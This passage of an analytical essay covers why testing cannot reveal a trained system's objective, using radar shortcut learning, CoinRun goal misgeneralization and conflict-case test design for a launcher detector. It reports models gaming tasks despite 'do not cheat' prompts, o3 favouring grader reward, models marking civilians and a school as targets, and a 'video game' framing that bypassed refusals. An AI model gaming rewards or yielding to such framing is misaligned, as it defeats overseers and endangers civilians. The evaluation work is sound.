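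Stating the intended objective in the instructions does not reliably prevent a system from pursuing something else. Rogero reproduces a 2025 METR experiment in which a model gamed its task in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the designer likely intended. The round percentages suggest a small number of runs, so the differences between prompts may mean little, but no wording brought the rate below 70%. In another experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 on statements about what people wanted and what the grading algorithm would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 favoured what the grader would reward, and did so increasingly as training went on.

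It is unclear whether more capable models game their tests more often. Two of the comparisons Rogero collects found that they generally do, though each found an exception in one company's models. A third comparison found the opposite.

### Many rules with the same score

Getting the reward exactly right does not help if two rules earn it equally, as the launcher rule and the pad rule do. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data. Training tries to minimise the average loss

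$$\mathcal{R}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\bigl[\ell(f(X),Y)\bigr]$$

where $P$ is the source of the training data, $f$ is the predictor, and $\ell$ measures how far its answer is from the label. A random held-out test estimates the same quantity, so it cannot separate two rules that training could not separate.

D'Amour and colleagues showed the effect by training 50 image classifiers on the same data with the same code. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training images. The classifiers' accuracy averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies of the images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the standard test was a poor guide to its score on the pixelated images. Any two classifiers disagreed about half the time on ObjectNet, a test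 set that shows familiar objects in varied settings, compared with 16% on the standard test.

They found something similar in ten classifiers of eye disease that differed only in the random start of their last stage of training. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on four types of camera included in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type that wasn't. So a buyer who checks a detector's stated confidence on familiar sensors could, by chance, receive a model that is either well or badly calibrated on the next sensor.

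The seed explains only a small part of the weakness, though. Pixelation lowered the 50 networks' scores by about 56 points on average, and the differences between networks were tiny by comparison. If an engineer retrained the launcher detector 50 times, all 50 copies might well rely on pads. Disagreement between retrained copies is therefore a useful warning sign, but agreement is weak evidence that they learned the intended rule.

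D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from cases in which the proxy improves the score. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink recorded a doctor's judgement, which may have used information missing from the photograph, so a classifier that ignored the ink would have scored worse. The launcher photographs could have the same defect. If haze hides some launchers and analysts labelled those images from other intelligence, a detector that uses the pad will score higher on the held-out test than one that uses only the vehicle. Choosing by test score would then select the wrong detector, and changing the random seed would not help.

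### What radar classifiers learned

When several rules score equally well, networks tend to learn whichever is easiest. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Rogero mentions a classifier that was meant to detect pneumonia in chest scans but learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia. Rogero treats this as reward hacking, but shortcut learning seems the better description, because the problem was which scans the training set contained, not how training scored the answers.

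The best military evidence comes from MSTAR, the radar benchmark on which Shaya's networks could name most vehicles from the background alone. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how far eight networks trained on whole images relied on the background. They divided each image into the target ($T$), its radar shadow ($H$) and the surrounding clutter ($C$), meaning the echoes from the ground. They then replaced the regions with noise in every combination and recorded how strongly the network favoured the right answer. If $v$ is that strength with only the listed regions intact, the contribution of the clutter is

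$$\phi_C = \tfrac13\bigl[v(C)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac16\bigl[v(CT)-v(T)\bigr]+\tfrac16\bigl[v(CH)-v(H)\bigr]+\tfrac13\bigl[v(CTH)-v(TH)\bigr]$$

This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. It averages what the clutter adds over every possible order of restoring the three regions.

Clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the strength of the response across the eight networks, all of which scored between 93% and 98% on the test images. The most accurate network, at 98.2%, also depended most on clutter, which contributed 49.7% of its response compared with 27.4% for the vehicle. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen this network. The 49.7% share does not mean that half its answers would change on new ground. Keeping the vehicle and swapping the clutter tests this more directly, and Shaya cites work by Geng and colleagues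 in which accuracy fell to 50–60% under that change.

The clutter is informative because the collectors often imaged all the examples of one vehicle type on the same background, according to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023). Li and colleagues note that all of the ground was flat grassland, but the height and moisture of the vegetation affect the echo. A person searching the images for an obvious giveaway like a pad would probably not have found one. When Li and colleagues evened out the brightness of the clutter across vehicle types, the networks relied on it less, but the larger networks still used its texture.

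More varied data does not necessarily remove the shortcut. Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes from ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. The network scored 96.8% on held-out images from those two scenes and 22.8% on the other three. A network that saw only a square around the vehicle scored 94.7% in the scenes it was trained on and 30.8% in the new ones, so the wider background had been lowering accuracy in new scenes, but removing it left most of the drop. Either most of the drop had some other cause, or the strip of ground still visible inside the square was enough to mislead the network.

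The viewing angle can also become a shortcut. Shaya trained a network on radar images of 30 vehicle types from two elevation angles and another 10 types from only one of them. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network recognised the 10 types at the unfamiliar angle only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle type had training images at that angle. It labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30 types. Shaya interprets this to mean that the network had learned to treat the angle itself as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. Armed forces could easily create the same pattern, since they can photograph their own vehicles from every side but an opponent's only from whatever angles they can get. The results come from a single-author preprint that tested only three pairs of angles, so they need repeating.

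People often illustrate this problem with the story of an army's neural network that was supposed to find tanks but learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. The writer Gwern Branwen traced many retellings and found no original report. The retellings disagree about the decade and about whether the network relied on the weather or something else. The radar studies are a better example because anyone can check their data.

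### Ten images in a thousand

A larger test of the usual kind is not much help in finding a shortcut. Suppose the shape rule and the pad rule agree on 99% of the images that the vendor's source produces. A random test of 1,000 images then contains about 10 on which they disagree. A detector that follows the pad rule gets those 10 wrong, which costs it one percentage point, so it might score 97% where a shape detector would score 98%. At 98% accuracy the standard error, the typical error due to the choice of images, is

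$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{1000}} \approx 0.0044$$

or about 0.4 points. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 0.9 points either way, which is nearly the whole difference between the two detectors.

The bigger difficulty is that the authority has only one detector and doesn't know what the other would have scored. A score of 97% could come from a pad detector or from a shape detector that misses a few more launchers in haze. With 100,000 images, the authority could measure the score to within about 0.1 points and still not know which detector it had.

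A shape detector would get nearly all of the 10 images right and a pad detector would get nearly all of them wrong, so even three or four would usually be enough to tell which one the system is. But testers can pick these images out of the thousand only if they have thought of pads as a possible shortcut and recorded which images contain one. They can also look for or create such images, known as conflict cases, instead of relying on a random sample to include them. If the two rules agree on 99.9% of images, a random test of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no conflict cases.

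### The coin at the end of the level

The same thing happens in systems that act. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agent earned points only for reaching the coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agent with the coin in random places, it still made its way skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

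Its score would not have made this obvious. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline that made random rightward moves and jumps picked it up in 55.50%, because coins are often in the way. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it died less often.

"Move right" was also a guess about the learned objective, and "go to the wall" would have explained the same runs. So Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent walked straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which supports "move right". A second component of the agent, called the critic, guided training by estimating how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts of the system had therefore learned different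 proxies, and anyone who had inferred the objective from the critic would have mispredicted the agent's behaviour.

A little variety in training was often enough to prevent the failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and their agent found coins anywhere. But in a maze game, an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for the corner unless the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training. Nobody seems to have a rule for how much variety a new task needs.

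A proxy can also be a useful step towards the goal. In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each one. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to pick up every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. A reconnaissance drone trained when fuel was scarce might similarly keep returning to refuel when it had plenty.

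The researchers deliberately built the coincidence into these small games, so we can't infer from them how often this happens in military systems.

### Why behaviour does not fix the objective

Langosco and colleagues had to propose objectives and test them because there is no way to calculate an agent's objective from its behaviour alone. Many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell proved a classic version of this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Take any reward, choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and add

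$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for every move from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\gamma$, a number below 1, is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run that starts in $s_0$, each state's $\Phi$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the first term:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

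(This requires $\Phi$ to be bounded, so that the last term goes to zero.) The agent can't change where it started, so the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best. If a drone earns a point for every second that a launcher is in view, engineers can add a bonus of this form for flying towards roads and a matching penalty for flying away from them. The best flight path stays the same, and someone watching it could not tell whether the reward included roads.

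This ambiguity is harmless to a tester, because the rewards are different ways of writing the same preferences, so they share the same best policy in every new environment. Langosco and colleagues, following Amin and Singh (2016), distinguish it from a more serious kind, in which rewards agree on everything the observer has seen but would call for different behaviour elsewhere. Rewards for watching launchers and for watching pads differ in this way.

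Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about a reward remains even with unlimited data of different kinds. Some of that ambiguity depends on how the environment works. An agent chooses an action by the average reward over the states that could follow, so its choices reveal nothing about the reward for an event that never occurs. If launchers never leave their pads, even a century of flight records could fit the launcher reward and the pad reward equally well. Once launchers start driving off, the two rewards lead to different flights.

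Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify its goal. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. A drone that circles an empty pad might have a reward for being near the pad and a good planner, or a reward for being near the launcher and a bad planner that keeps predicting the launcher will return.

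They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and they show that absurd explanations are about as simple as any. One combines a reward of 1 for whatever the drone actually does with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Any explanation needs code that reproduces the drone's behaviour, and this one adds only a few lines to that code. Another reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner minimise it. The behaviour is identical and the program hardly any longer, but the drone now appears to seek what it would otherwise be avoiding. Choosing between such explanations requires an assumption about how well the system plans.

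Armstrong and Mindermann studied how to infer human preferences, but engineers know more about a drone than anyone does about a person. They know that training increased the drone's reward, and they can test separately how well it navigates and predicts. This lets them rule out the absurd explanations, but they still can't tell whether the drone is pursuing launchers or pads, because the training reward was the same for both.

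The inference can work if the assumptions are strong enough. Langosco and colleagues tried it on simulated walks across a 20-by-20 grid, assuming that every possible goal was a square and comparing goal-directed walkers with ones that only react to what is in front of them. They calculated a 99.99% probability that a walker that went efficiently to the wrong square was goal-directed, and about 7% for one that got lost. They acknowledge that in larger environments it is hard to say beforehand which objectives are plausible, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

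### Whether only reachable differences matter

A practical tester could reply that none of this matters much, because the authority has to predict what the system will do and need not distinguish between objectives that lead to the same actions in every situation the system can get into. This is right about the road bonus and about some real deployments. For example, a pad detector would be adequate if every launcher within range had to use a pad.

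Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter who can change how the environment works at will can recover an agent's reward, as far as that is possible in principle, in a small number of experiments. But they assume that the agent always plans perfectly, which no trained system does. Test range staff also have far less control over terrain and weather, and even less over the opposing side.

The reply works only if testers can cover the reachable situations. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as snow, tarmac, netting and a nearby tanker, already make more than a million combinations. Testers will try a few hundred and expect the system to behave similarly in the rest, but that expectation depends on which rule they think the system learned. A tester who thinks it learned the launcher's shape will expect it to cope with a launcher on tarmac under snow, and one who thinks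 it learned pads will not. So testers still need to know what objective the system learned to predict its behaviour in any reachable situation that nobody has tested.

The prediction also assumes that the system in use pursues the objective that testers observed. This may not hold for a system that hides its objective during tests or for a language-model agent whose goals drift over a long task. The set of situations the system can reach isn't fixed either. A control policy creates some of them by its own actions, so a drone with better navigation can get into places its predecessor never reached. An opponent creates others, sometimes just by moving a launcher from its pad to a road.

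## Designing tests on which rival objectives disagree

Testers can move a launcher from its pad to a road before an opponent does, and see whether the detector still finds it. Random tests seldom include conflict cases like this one, so testers have to plan for them.

Testers first write down what the system would do under the intended objective and which other rules the training data would also have rewarded. They then find cases where those rules would lead to different behaviour, and record the behaviour expected under each rule before running the test and updating their opinion.

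### From an objective to a list of rivals

"Find launchers" is too vague to test. A testable version might require an alarm on every image in which two analysts, using other intelligence, agree that a launcher is present and at least 20 pixels long, and no alarm on any other image. Writing this down often exposes decisions that nobody has made, such as whether commanders want an alarm for a burnt-out launcher or an inflatable decoy. An officer planning strikes probably doesn't want wrecks flagged, but an officer counting enemy losses does. Until commanders decide, nobody can say whether an alarm on a wreck is an error.

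To list the rival objectives, testers look at how people collected the training images and note any differences between images with launchers and images without them. Pads are the obvious difference here, but there may be others. Analysts may have cropped the images so that every launcher sits near the centre, or the launcher images may come from one satellite and the empty fields from another. If the collection contains no other long vehicles, "flag any long vehicle" would score as well as "flag launchers".

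Testers can partly automate this search by training a separate model on information that shouldn't be enough to give the answer, such as images with the vehicle blanked out (as Shaya did with radar images) or just the date, sensor and file size. If that model predicts the labels well, the data contains a proxy. The vendor's detector may not use that proxy, but the proxy still belongs on the list.

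### Four scenes for the launcher detector

A scene can contain a launcher, a pad, both or neither. Four simple rules give these answers:

| Rule | Launcher on a pad | Launcher on a road | Empty pad | Empty road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag launchers | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Flag pads | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Flag only a launcher on a pad | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
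| Flag either one | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |

The vendor's photographs show only launchers on pads and places with neither, so all four rules give the same answers on them. Testing with launchers on roads rules out "flag pads", but a detector that passes could still be flagging anything that is either a launcher or a pad, and would raise an alarm on every empty pad in the country. Testers therefore also need photographs of empty pads. The two mixed rules are realistic possibilities, since Li and colleagues found that radar networks drew on both the vehicle and the ground around it.

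Real detectors make mistakes, so each rule predicts a rate of alarms and not a certain answer. Suppose the testers expect a detector that follows the launcher's shape to raise an alarm on 95% of launchers on roads, and a pad detector to do so on 5%, when some patch of ground happens to resemble a pad. An alarm is then $0.95/0.05 = 19$ times as likely under the shape rule, and a miss is 19 times as likely under the pad rule. For independent cases these ratios multiply:

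$$\frac{P(\text{shape}\mid\text{results})}{P(\text{pad}\mid\text{results})} = \frac{P(\text{shape})}{P(\text{pad})}\times 19^{\,\text{alarms}-\text{misses}}$$

Three alarms in three cases favour the shape rule by $19^3$, or 6,859 to 1. A tester who initially thought the pad rule ten times as likely should still end up favouring the shape rule by about 686 to 1.

The cases do have to be independent, so the vehicle, the road, the weather and the day should all vary.

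Testers can't copy the 95% prediction from the vendor's recall figure, because a launcher may be harder to make out on dark asphalt than on pale dirt. If realistic predictions for the two rates are 70% and 20%, one alarm favours the shape rule by only 3.5 to 1, and it takes seven in a row to reach about 6,400 to 1. Testers can sharpen the predictions by first showing the images to analysts and keeping only those in which the analysts can recognise the vehicle without help from its surroundings. If the detector then misses the vehicle, the image probably did contain enough information to find it.

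Testers should fix the predictions in advance because people can explain away almost any result afterwards. If the detector misses half the launchers on roads, the vendor can blame glare. That excuse is much weaker if the vendor looked at the same images before the test and agreed that a shape detector should find 95% of the launchers. The testers should also set the alarm threshold to the value operators will use.

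### Rivals nobody thought of

The calculation compares only the rules on the list. Suppose the testers try ten launchers on roads and get seven alarms and three misses. The result favours the shape rule over the pad rule by $19^4$, or about 130,000 to 1. Yet the shape rule still fits badly, because a detector that finds 95% of such launchers would miss three or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. Perhaps the detector responds to the wheel tracks leading up to a vehicle, which showed only on the seven roads that were dirt. Testers should check how well the winning rule fits as well as how far ahead it is, and look for something the misses have in common.

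Test results that fit the intended objective may also fit a rival that nobody has considered. If a detector raises an alarm for launchers on ten different roads, it could be flagging launchers or any long vehicle, and testers can't tell which until they try fuel tankers and buses. To find rivals that the first team missed, a second team can draw up its own list of possible objectives without seeing the first one. Testers can also have the vendor retrain the detector several times and examine images on which the copies disagree. The vendor's engineers know the training data best, but they have an interest in keeping the list of rivals short.

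No method guarantees that the list is complete, so testers can claim only that the detector's behaviour fits the launcher rule better than it fits the listed alternatives.

Conflict cases also become less useful once the vendor knows what they test. If the vendor learns that the detector failed on roads and adds roadside launchers to the training set, the next version may pass the same test by flagging long shapes on dirt or tarmac. The authority therefore needs to keep some backgrounds secret, such as farmyards or snow, and replace them once the vendor has seen them.

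### Where the cases come from

Real photographs of launchers away from their pads are the most convincing evidence, but they are scarce and biased. Analysts often recognise a launcher partly by its surroundings, so the ones they found on roads are probably those that were easiest to see. A launcher on a road may also be moving, have its missile lowered, or have been photographed by a different sensor. If the detector misses it, any of these differences could be the reason.

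Testers can instead stage the scene by parking a launcher, or a vehicle that resembles one, wherever they like. They then know the right answer for certain and can photograph the same vehicle on a pad an hour later. But they seldom have the opponent's actual launcher, and a test range has a limited variety of roads and soils. Staging can also create new proxies, such as the repeated backgrounds in MSTAR.

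Computer-generated images remove most of these limits. With a digital model of a launcher, testers can place it on a thousand roads at every hour of the day. But the detector may respond to artefacts in the images, such as overly clean edges, repeated textures or the absence of real sensor noise.

Artefacts can make a detector look better or worse than it is. An unfamiliar texture might make it miss launchers it would find in a photograph. But if the vendor had too few real launchers and added generated ones to the training set, the detector may have learned that generated-looking objects are launchers. It would then flag a digital launcher on a road, and the testers would wrongly conclude that it had recognised the shape.

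Two controls help catch this. Testers can generate the same roads with a bus on them, because a detector that reacts to the rendering will flag the bus too. They can also build a digital copy of a scene they have photographed and compare the detector's scores on the two. Agreement on 50 such pairs would be a reason to trust the other generated images, at least for similar scenes.

Editing a real photograph gives the cleanest comparison because testers can move the launcher from the pad to a road without changing the vehicle, but in practice the edit introduces other differences. The pasted vehicle may have a visible seam around it or a shadow that falls the wrong way. Radar images are even harder to edit because part of the signal bounces off both the ground and the vehicle, so a vehicle cut out of a grassland image includes some signal from the grassland.

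Testers can measure the effect of the editing itself with a sham edit, in which they cut the launcher out and paste it onto another pad. Suppose the detector finds 98% of launchers in the untouched photographs, 90% after the sham edit and 40% when the launcher is pasted onto a road. The editing then seems to lower detection by about 8 points and the change of ground by about 50. Without the sham edit, the testers might have attributed all 58 points to the change of ground. Experiments that mask part of an image need a similar control.

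The methods work best together. Testers can use edited and generated images to search a wide range of scenes cheaply, then stage the few that seem to matter most. If a detector misses generated launchers under netting but finds real ones under real netting, this suggests that the generator doesn't reproduce such scenes accurately.

### Changes that should make no difference

An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer and checks whether the answer stays the same. If $f$ is the detector, $x_i$ an image and $T$ the change, the share of answers that flip is

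$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_i)\neq f(T(x_i))\bigr]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. Darkening the soil around a vehicle, for example, should not turn a launcher into something else.

Testers don't need labels for this test, so an authority that distrusts its target database can still run it. They may not know which of a detector's 200 alarms are correct, but if darkening the soil removes 60 of them, the detector depends on the soil. Recording the detector's scores as well as its alarms is useful because a score that falls from 0.99 to 0.60 may still produce an alarm in the test but not in haze.

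A program that never raises an alarm passes every invariance test, so testers should also make changes that ought to alter the output, such as removing the launcher. A program that detects the pad instead of the launcher will pass any invariance test that doesn't change the pad, so testers have to choose changes that affect the proxies on their list.

Testers need some expertise to decide which changes to an image should make no difference. Snow doesn't change what a launcher is, but it can hide one, so a system that misses it may lack the information needed to detect it. Turning an ordinary overhead photograph upside down is harmless for most purposes, but shadows in a radar image point away from the sensor, so the same rotation creates a scene that no sensor in that position could record.

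Testers can change the scene while a control policy is acting. Suppose a drone trained to keep a launcher in view stays at the pad when the launcher drives away. It may have learned to watch pads, or it may be unable to track a moving vehicle. Testers can check whether tracking is the problem by having the launcher drive around inside a very large pad. If the drone follows it there but stops at the edge, poor tracking is no longer a good explanation. They can also run an invariance test by repainting the pad or having the drone approach from another direction, neither of which should affect whether it follows.

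### The Vals study

Language models that accept images are harder to diagnose, because they can also refuse. On 17 November 2026, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of the evaluation company Vals published a study of whether such models would help select targets. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), they tested 14 models from eight developers.

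Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three settings. In the first, models marked targets in drone images of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The images showed soldiers, civilians, ambulances and medics, and most were computer-generated. In the second, models reported whether people were visible from a drone. Each positive report led to a simulated strike, and the model then saw the aftermath. In the third, models marked targets in real satellite images of Minab, where an American strike had hit a school in February.

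GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to the drone images when given plain requests, and in 92% when the researchers described the scene as a video game. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* reports a smaller rise for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from 36% to 82%. NDTV reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of responses even without the game description.

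The game description works as an invariance test because it doesn't change who is in the picture. Marking targets in a real game hurts nobody, but anyone can claim that it's a game and the model can't check, so a safeguard that this claim can disable offers little protection.

Astra's 6% looks mainly like a weak refusal rather than poor perception. CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026), a Russian report, says that OpenAI's models mostly refused plain requests or returned empty lists. An empty list could mean that the model saw nothing to mark, but the jump to 92% makes that unlikely in most cases.

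Training may have taught the model to refuse requests that seem real, rather than requests that could get someone killed. The two rules would have given the same result on most training examples, much as the pad and launcher rules did. The developer could give the model the same description in a separate conversation and ask whether the people might be real. If it answers yes and still marks them, the refusal has failed even though the model recognises the danger. If it answers no, the refusal may work as trained but depend on a belief that any user can change. The answer is only partial evidence, because a model's statements about its beliefs may not match what drives its behaviour, and evaluation awareness could affect both.

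Vals and a military buyer would also interpret the 92% differently. Vals treats marking a target as a failure, because it was testing safeguards against misuse. The buyer would want the model to mark an armoured vehicle but not the ambulance beside it, and would count a refusal as a failure too. The share of responses with at least one target is of little use to that buyer, because it counts a response that marks only a tank the same as one that marks a tank and an ambulance. Vals did find that models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. NDTV describes one scene in which Opus 5.5 marked about 14 separate civilians.

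The strike reports come closer to separating what a model perceives from what it does. Most models carried on after seeing casualties that their reports had led to. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, describes a run in which Opus 5.5 helped to identify four adults and two small children before it stopped. The model wrote that its answers seemed to be "serving as the confirmation step before strikes on people". It evidently could recognise the people and work out its role, but it did so late. To find out why, testers could show a model the aftermath before it makes any reports. If it refuses at once, it probably needed the evidence. If it still makes several reports first, momentum from earlier answers can't explain the delay.

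### Why a model might mark the school

Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school in 22 of 32 plain trials, or 69%, with a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 82%. The interval estimates how often the model would mark this school in repeats of the same test. It does not cover other schools, because all 32 trials used this one.

With the game description, Opus 5.5 marked the school 23 times, which is no detectable change, so refusals did little to protect the school in the plain trials. Several explanations remain. The model may be unable to tell a school from a barracks in a satellite image. It may recognise the school but mark whatever stands next to a military compound, a proxy very like the pad. Or it may have recognised the town and relied on old documents that describe the building as part of the naval base.

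Testers could first ask the model, in a separate conversation, what the building is. If it usually answers "a school", poor perception is an unlikely cause. They could then show the model schools and storage buildings of similar size in unfamiliar towns, with some of each beside bases and some elsewhere. A model that marks schools only when they are beside a base is probably using the location. Until somebody runs such tests, either poor perception or a wrong objective could explain the 69%.

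OpenAI's three models never marked the school in the plain trials, but with the game description GPT-6 Astra marked it in 28% of trials, GPT-6 Luna in 34% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 41%, according to EconoTimes. The zeros therefore don't show that these models had recognised a school and spared it, because a model that refuses to mark anything will also never mark a school. A military buyer might receive a version with fewer refusals, so the buyer needs to know how often the model marks a protected building when it marks something. A count that includes refusals doesn't provide that rate.

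Vals also compared older and newer models on the satellite images. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of responses, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. The researchers link the rise to Anthropic's January 2026 version of the document that sets out how Claude should behave, which they say dropped the earlier version's emphasis on peacefulness. That could be the reason, but Opus 5.5 presumably differs from Opus 4.5 in many other ways, including how well it reads images. The direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on each version of the document, and only Anthropic could do that.

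### What Vals did not measure

The study did not measure targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict, or performance in real military systems. The models never had to decide on a strike. Vals had no access to the government versions of these models, as the syndicated story notes, and the set-up left out legal checks and human review. An authority can't use the results to estimate how often a fielded system would mark an ambulance, but they are a reason to test for it.

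Anthropic said that the examples clearly broke its rules, that it bans users who do such things, and that more safeguards were coming. In a statement quoted by NDTV, it called the outcomes "not acceptable". Its spokesperson said the study assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any real military operation, but Vals says it was investigating whether models would refuse. The two descriptions imply different repairs, since better image recognition would not make a model more likely to refuse. The published results don't show which repair would help in the case of the school.

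OpenAI said it prohibits such uses and was working on updates that cover drones and drone software. Google said its models aren't intended for these purposes. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg, and a Pentagon official said the department doesn't comment on external reports.

No classifier blocked any of the responses to the researchers' requests. Developers had already recognised the general risk. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) had argued that its capability tests showed the need for safety measures such as a new classifier.

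### Knowing the rules and following them

Another way to test a language model is to ask it about the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tests 21 commercial models with 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and the US military's Joint Ethics Regulation. It sorts the prompts into 12 categories using a standard military account of decision-making (observe, orient, decide, act), scores the models on accuracy and refusal, and reports critical gaps.

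A low score on a test of legal knowledge is informative, because a model that doesn't know ambulances are legally protected can't be relied on to spare them. A high score is much weaker evidence, because the model might answer every question about ambulances correctly and still mark one as a target when asked to pick targets from an image of a battlefield. The wording of a question mentions the ambulance and suggests that a rule applies, but with an image the model has to notice both for itself.

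The two kinds of test are more useful together. Testers can ask a model whether an ambulance is a lawful target, ask it in a separate conversation what vehicle an image shows, and then give it the same image with a request for military targets. If it doesn't know the rule or can't identify the ambulance, it has a capability problem that better training data might fix. If it gets both right and marks the ambulance as a target anyway, it is acting on something other than that knowledge, such as a tendency to give users whatever they ask for. Readers can't use the published Vals or ARMOR figures to distinguish these two problems.

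Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured conduct more directly by having language models act as agents over many turns of a simulated conflict. The measures include a civilian target rate and a rate for dual-use targets, which serve both civilian and military purposes. The benchmark also covers regional bias, which can be checked with an invariance test, because moving the same conflict to another part of the world shouldn't change which objects a model is willing to strike.

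Even tests of conduct usually leave out the people who would use the model. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that existing tests reveal little about how systems behave in hierarchical settings under time pressure, or how far operators come to rely on them. If the model marks an ambulance as a target, an operator might notice and remove it, or might accept it because the model was right the previous fifty times. To find out, testers have to give an operator and a model working together cases where the objectives conflict, without telling the operator which cases they are.

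## Testing against an opponent who adapts

Testers can build conflict cases only for rules they have thought of. An opponent will look for other weaknesses and keep using any that work, so an average error rate is a poor guide to how a system will perform against one.

A test set mixes several kinds of situation. If kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the test, and the system gets a share $e_i$ of those cases wrong, the overall error is

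$$E = \sum_i p_i e_i$$

Suppose a detector is wrong 90% of the time in one difficult setting, such as launchers under trees, and 1% of the time everywhere else. If the difficult setting makes up 1% of the test, the overall error rate is $0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.01$, or 1.9%, and the vendor can report 98.1% accuracy. But the opponent decides where the launchers go. Even if the detector's error rate in each setting stays the same, accuracy falls to about 46% when the opponent moves 60% of encounters into the difficult setting, and to 10% when it moves all of them.

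Test accuracy can also mislead a vendor about which fault to repair. Halving the error in either the ordinary settings or the awkward one raises test accuracy from 98.1% to 98.6%. Against the opponent who moves 60% of encounters into the awkward setting, halving the error in ordinary settings leaves accuracy at about 46%, while halving it in the awkward setting raises accuracy to 73%.

An opponent can't freely choose what share of its launchers to put under trees. Trees may be scarce, and a launcher under them may take longer to fire. The authority therefore needs to know the worst error rate an opponent could cause with tactics it would be willing to use. To find that rate, testers have to try to cause errors with those tactics themselves.

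### Somersaults and a cardboard box

Eight US Marines once used almost no equipment to try to evade a system that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had developed to identify people. Hauptman (2023), in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*, retells the story from a book by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst. According to Business Insider, DARPA's engineers spent six days improving the system with a team of Marines. The Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, and another walked up holding branches from a fir tree. Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes* reports that the robot detected none of the eight.

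The somersaults are the most informative part. A detector may miss a person in a box simply because the box hides them, but the two somersaulting Marines were presumably in plain view. This suggests that the system relied on an upright posture or a walking gait, either of which would have been a good proxy for "person" if the Marines mostly walked during the six days of training.

This is an anecdote about one prototype, and the accounts don't include repeated trials or a count of failed attempts. It still gives a rough idea of what an attack requires, since the Marines needed about a day and no access to the software.

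### Patches, decoys and tyres

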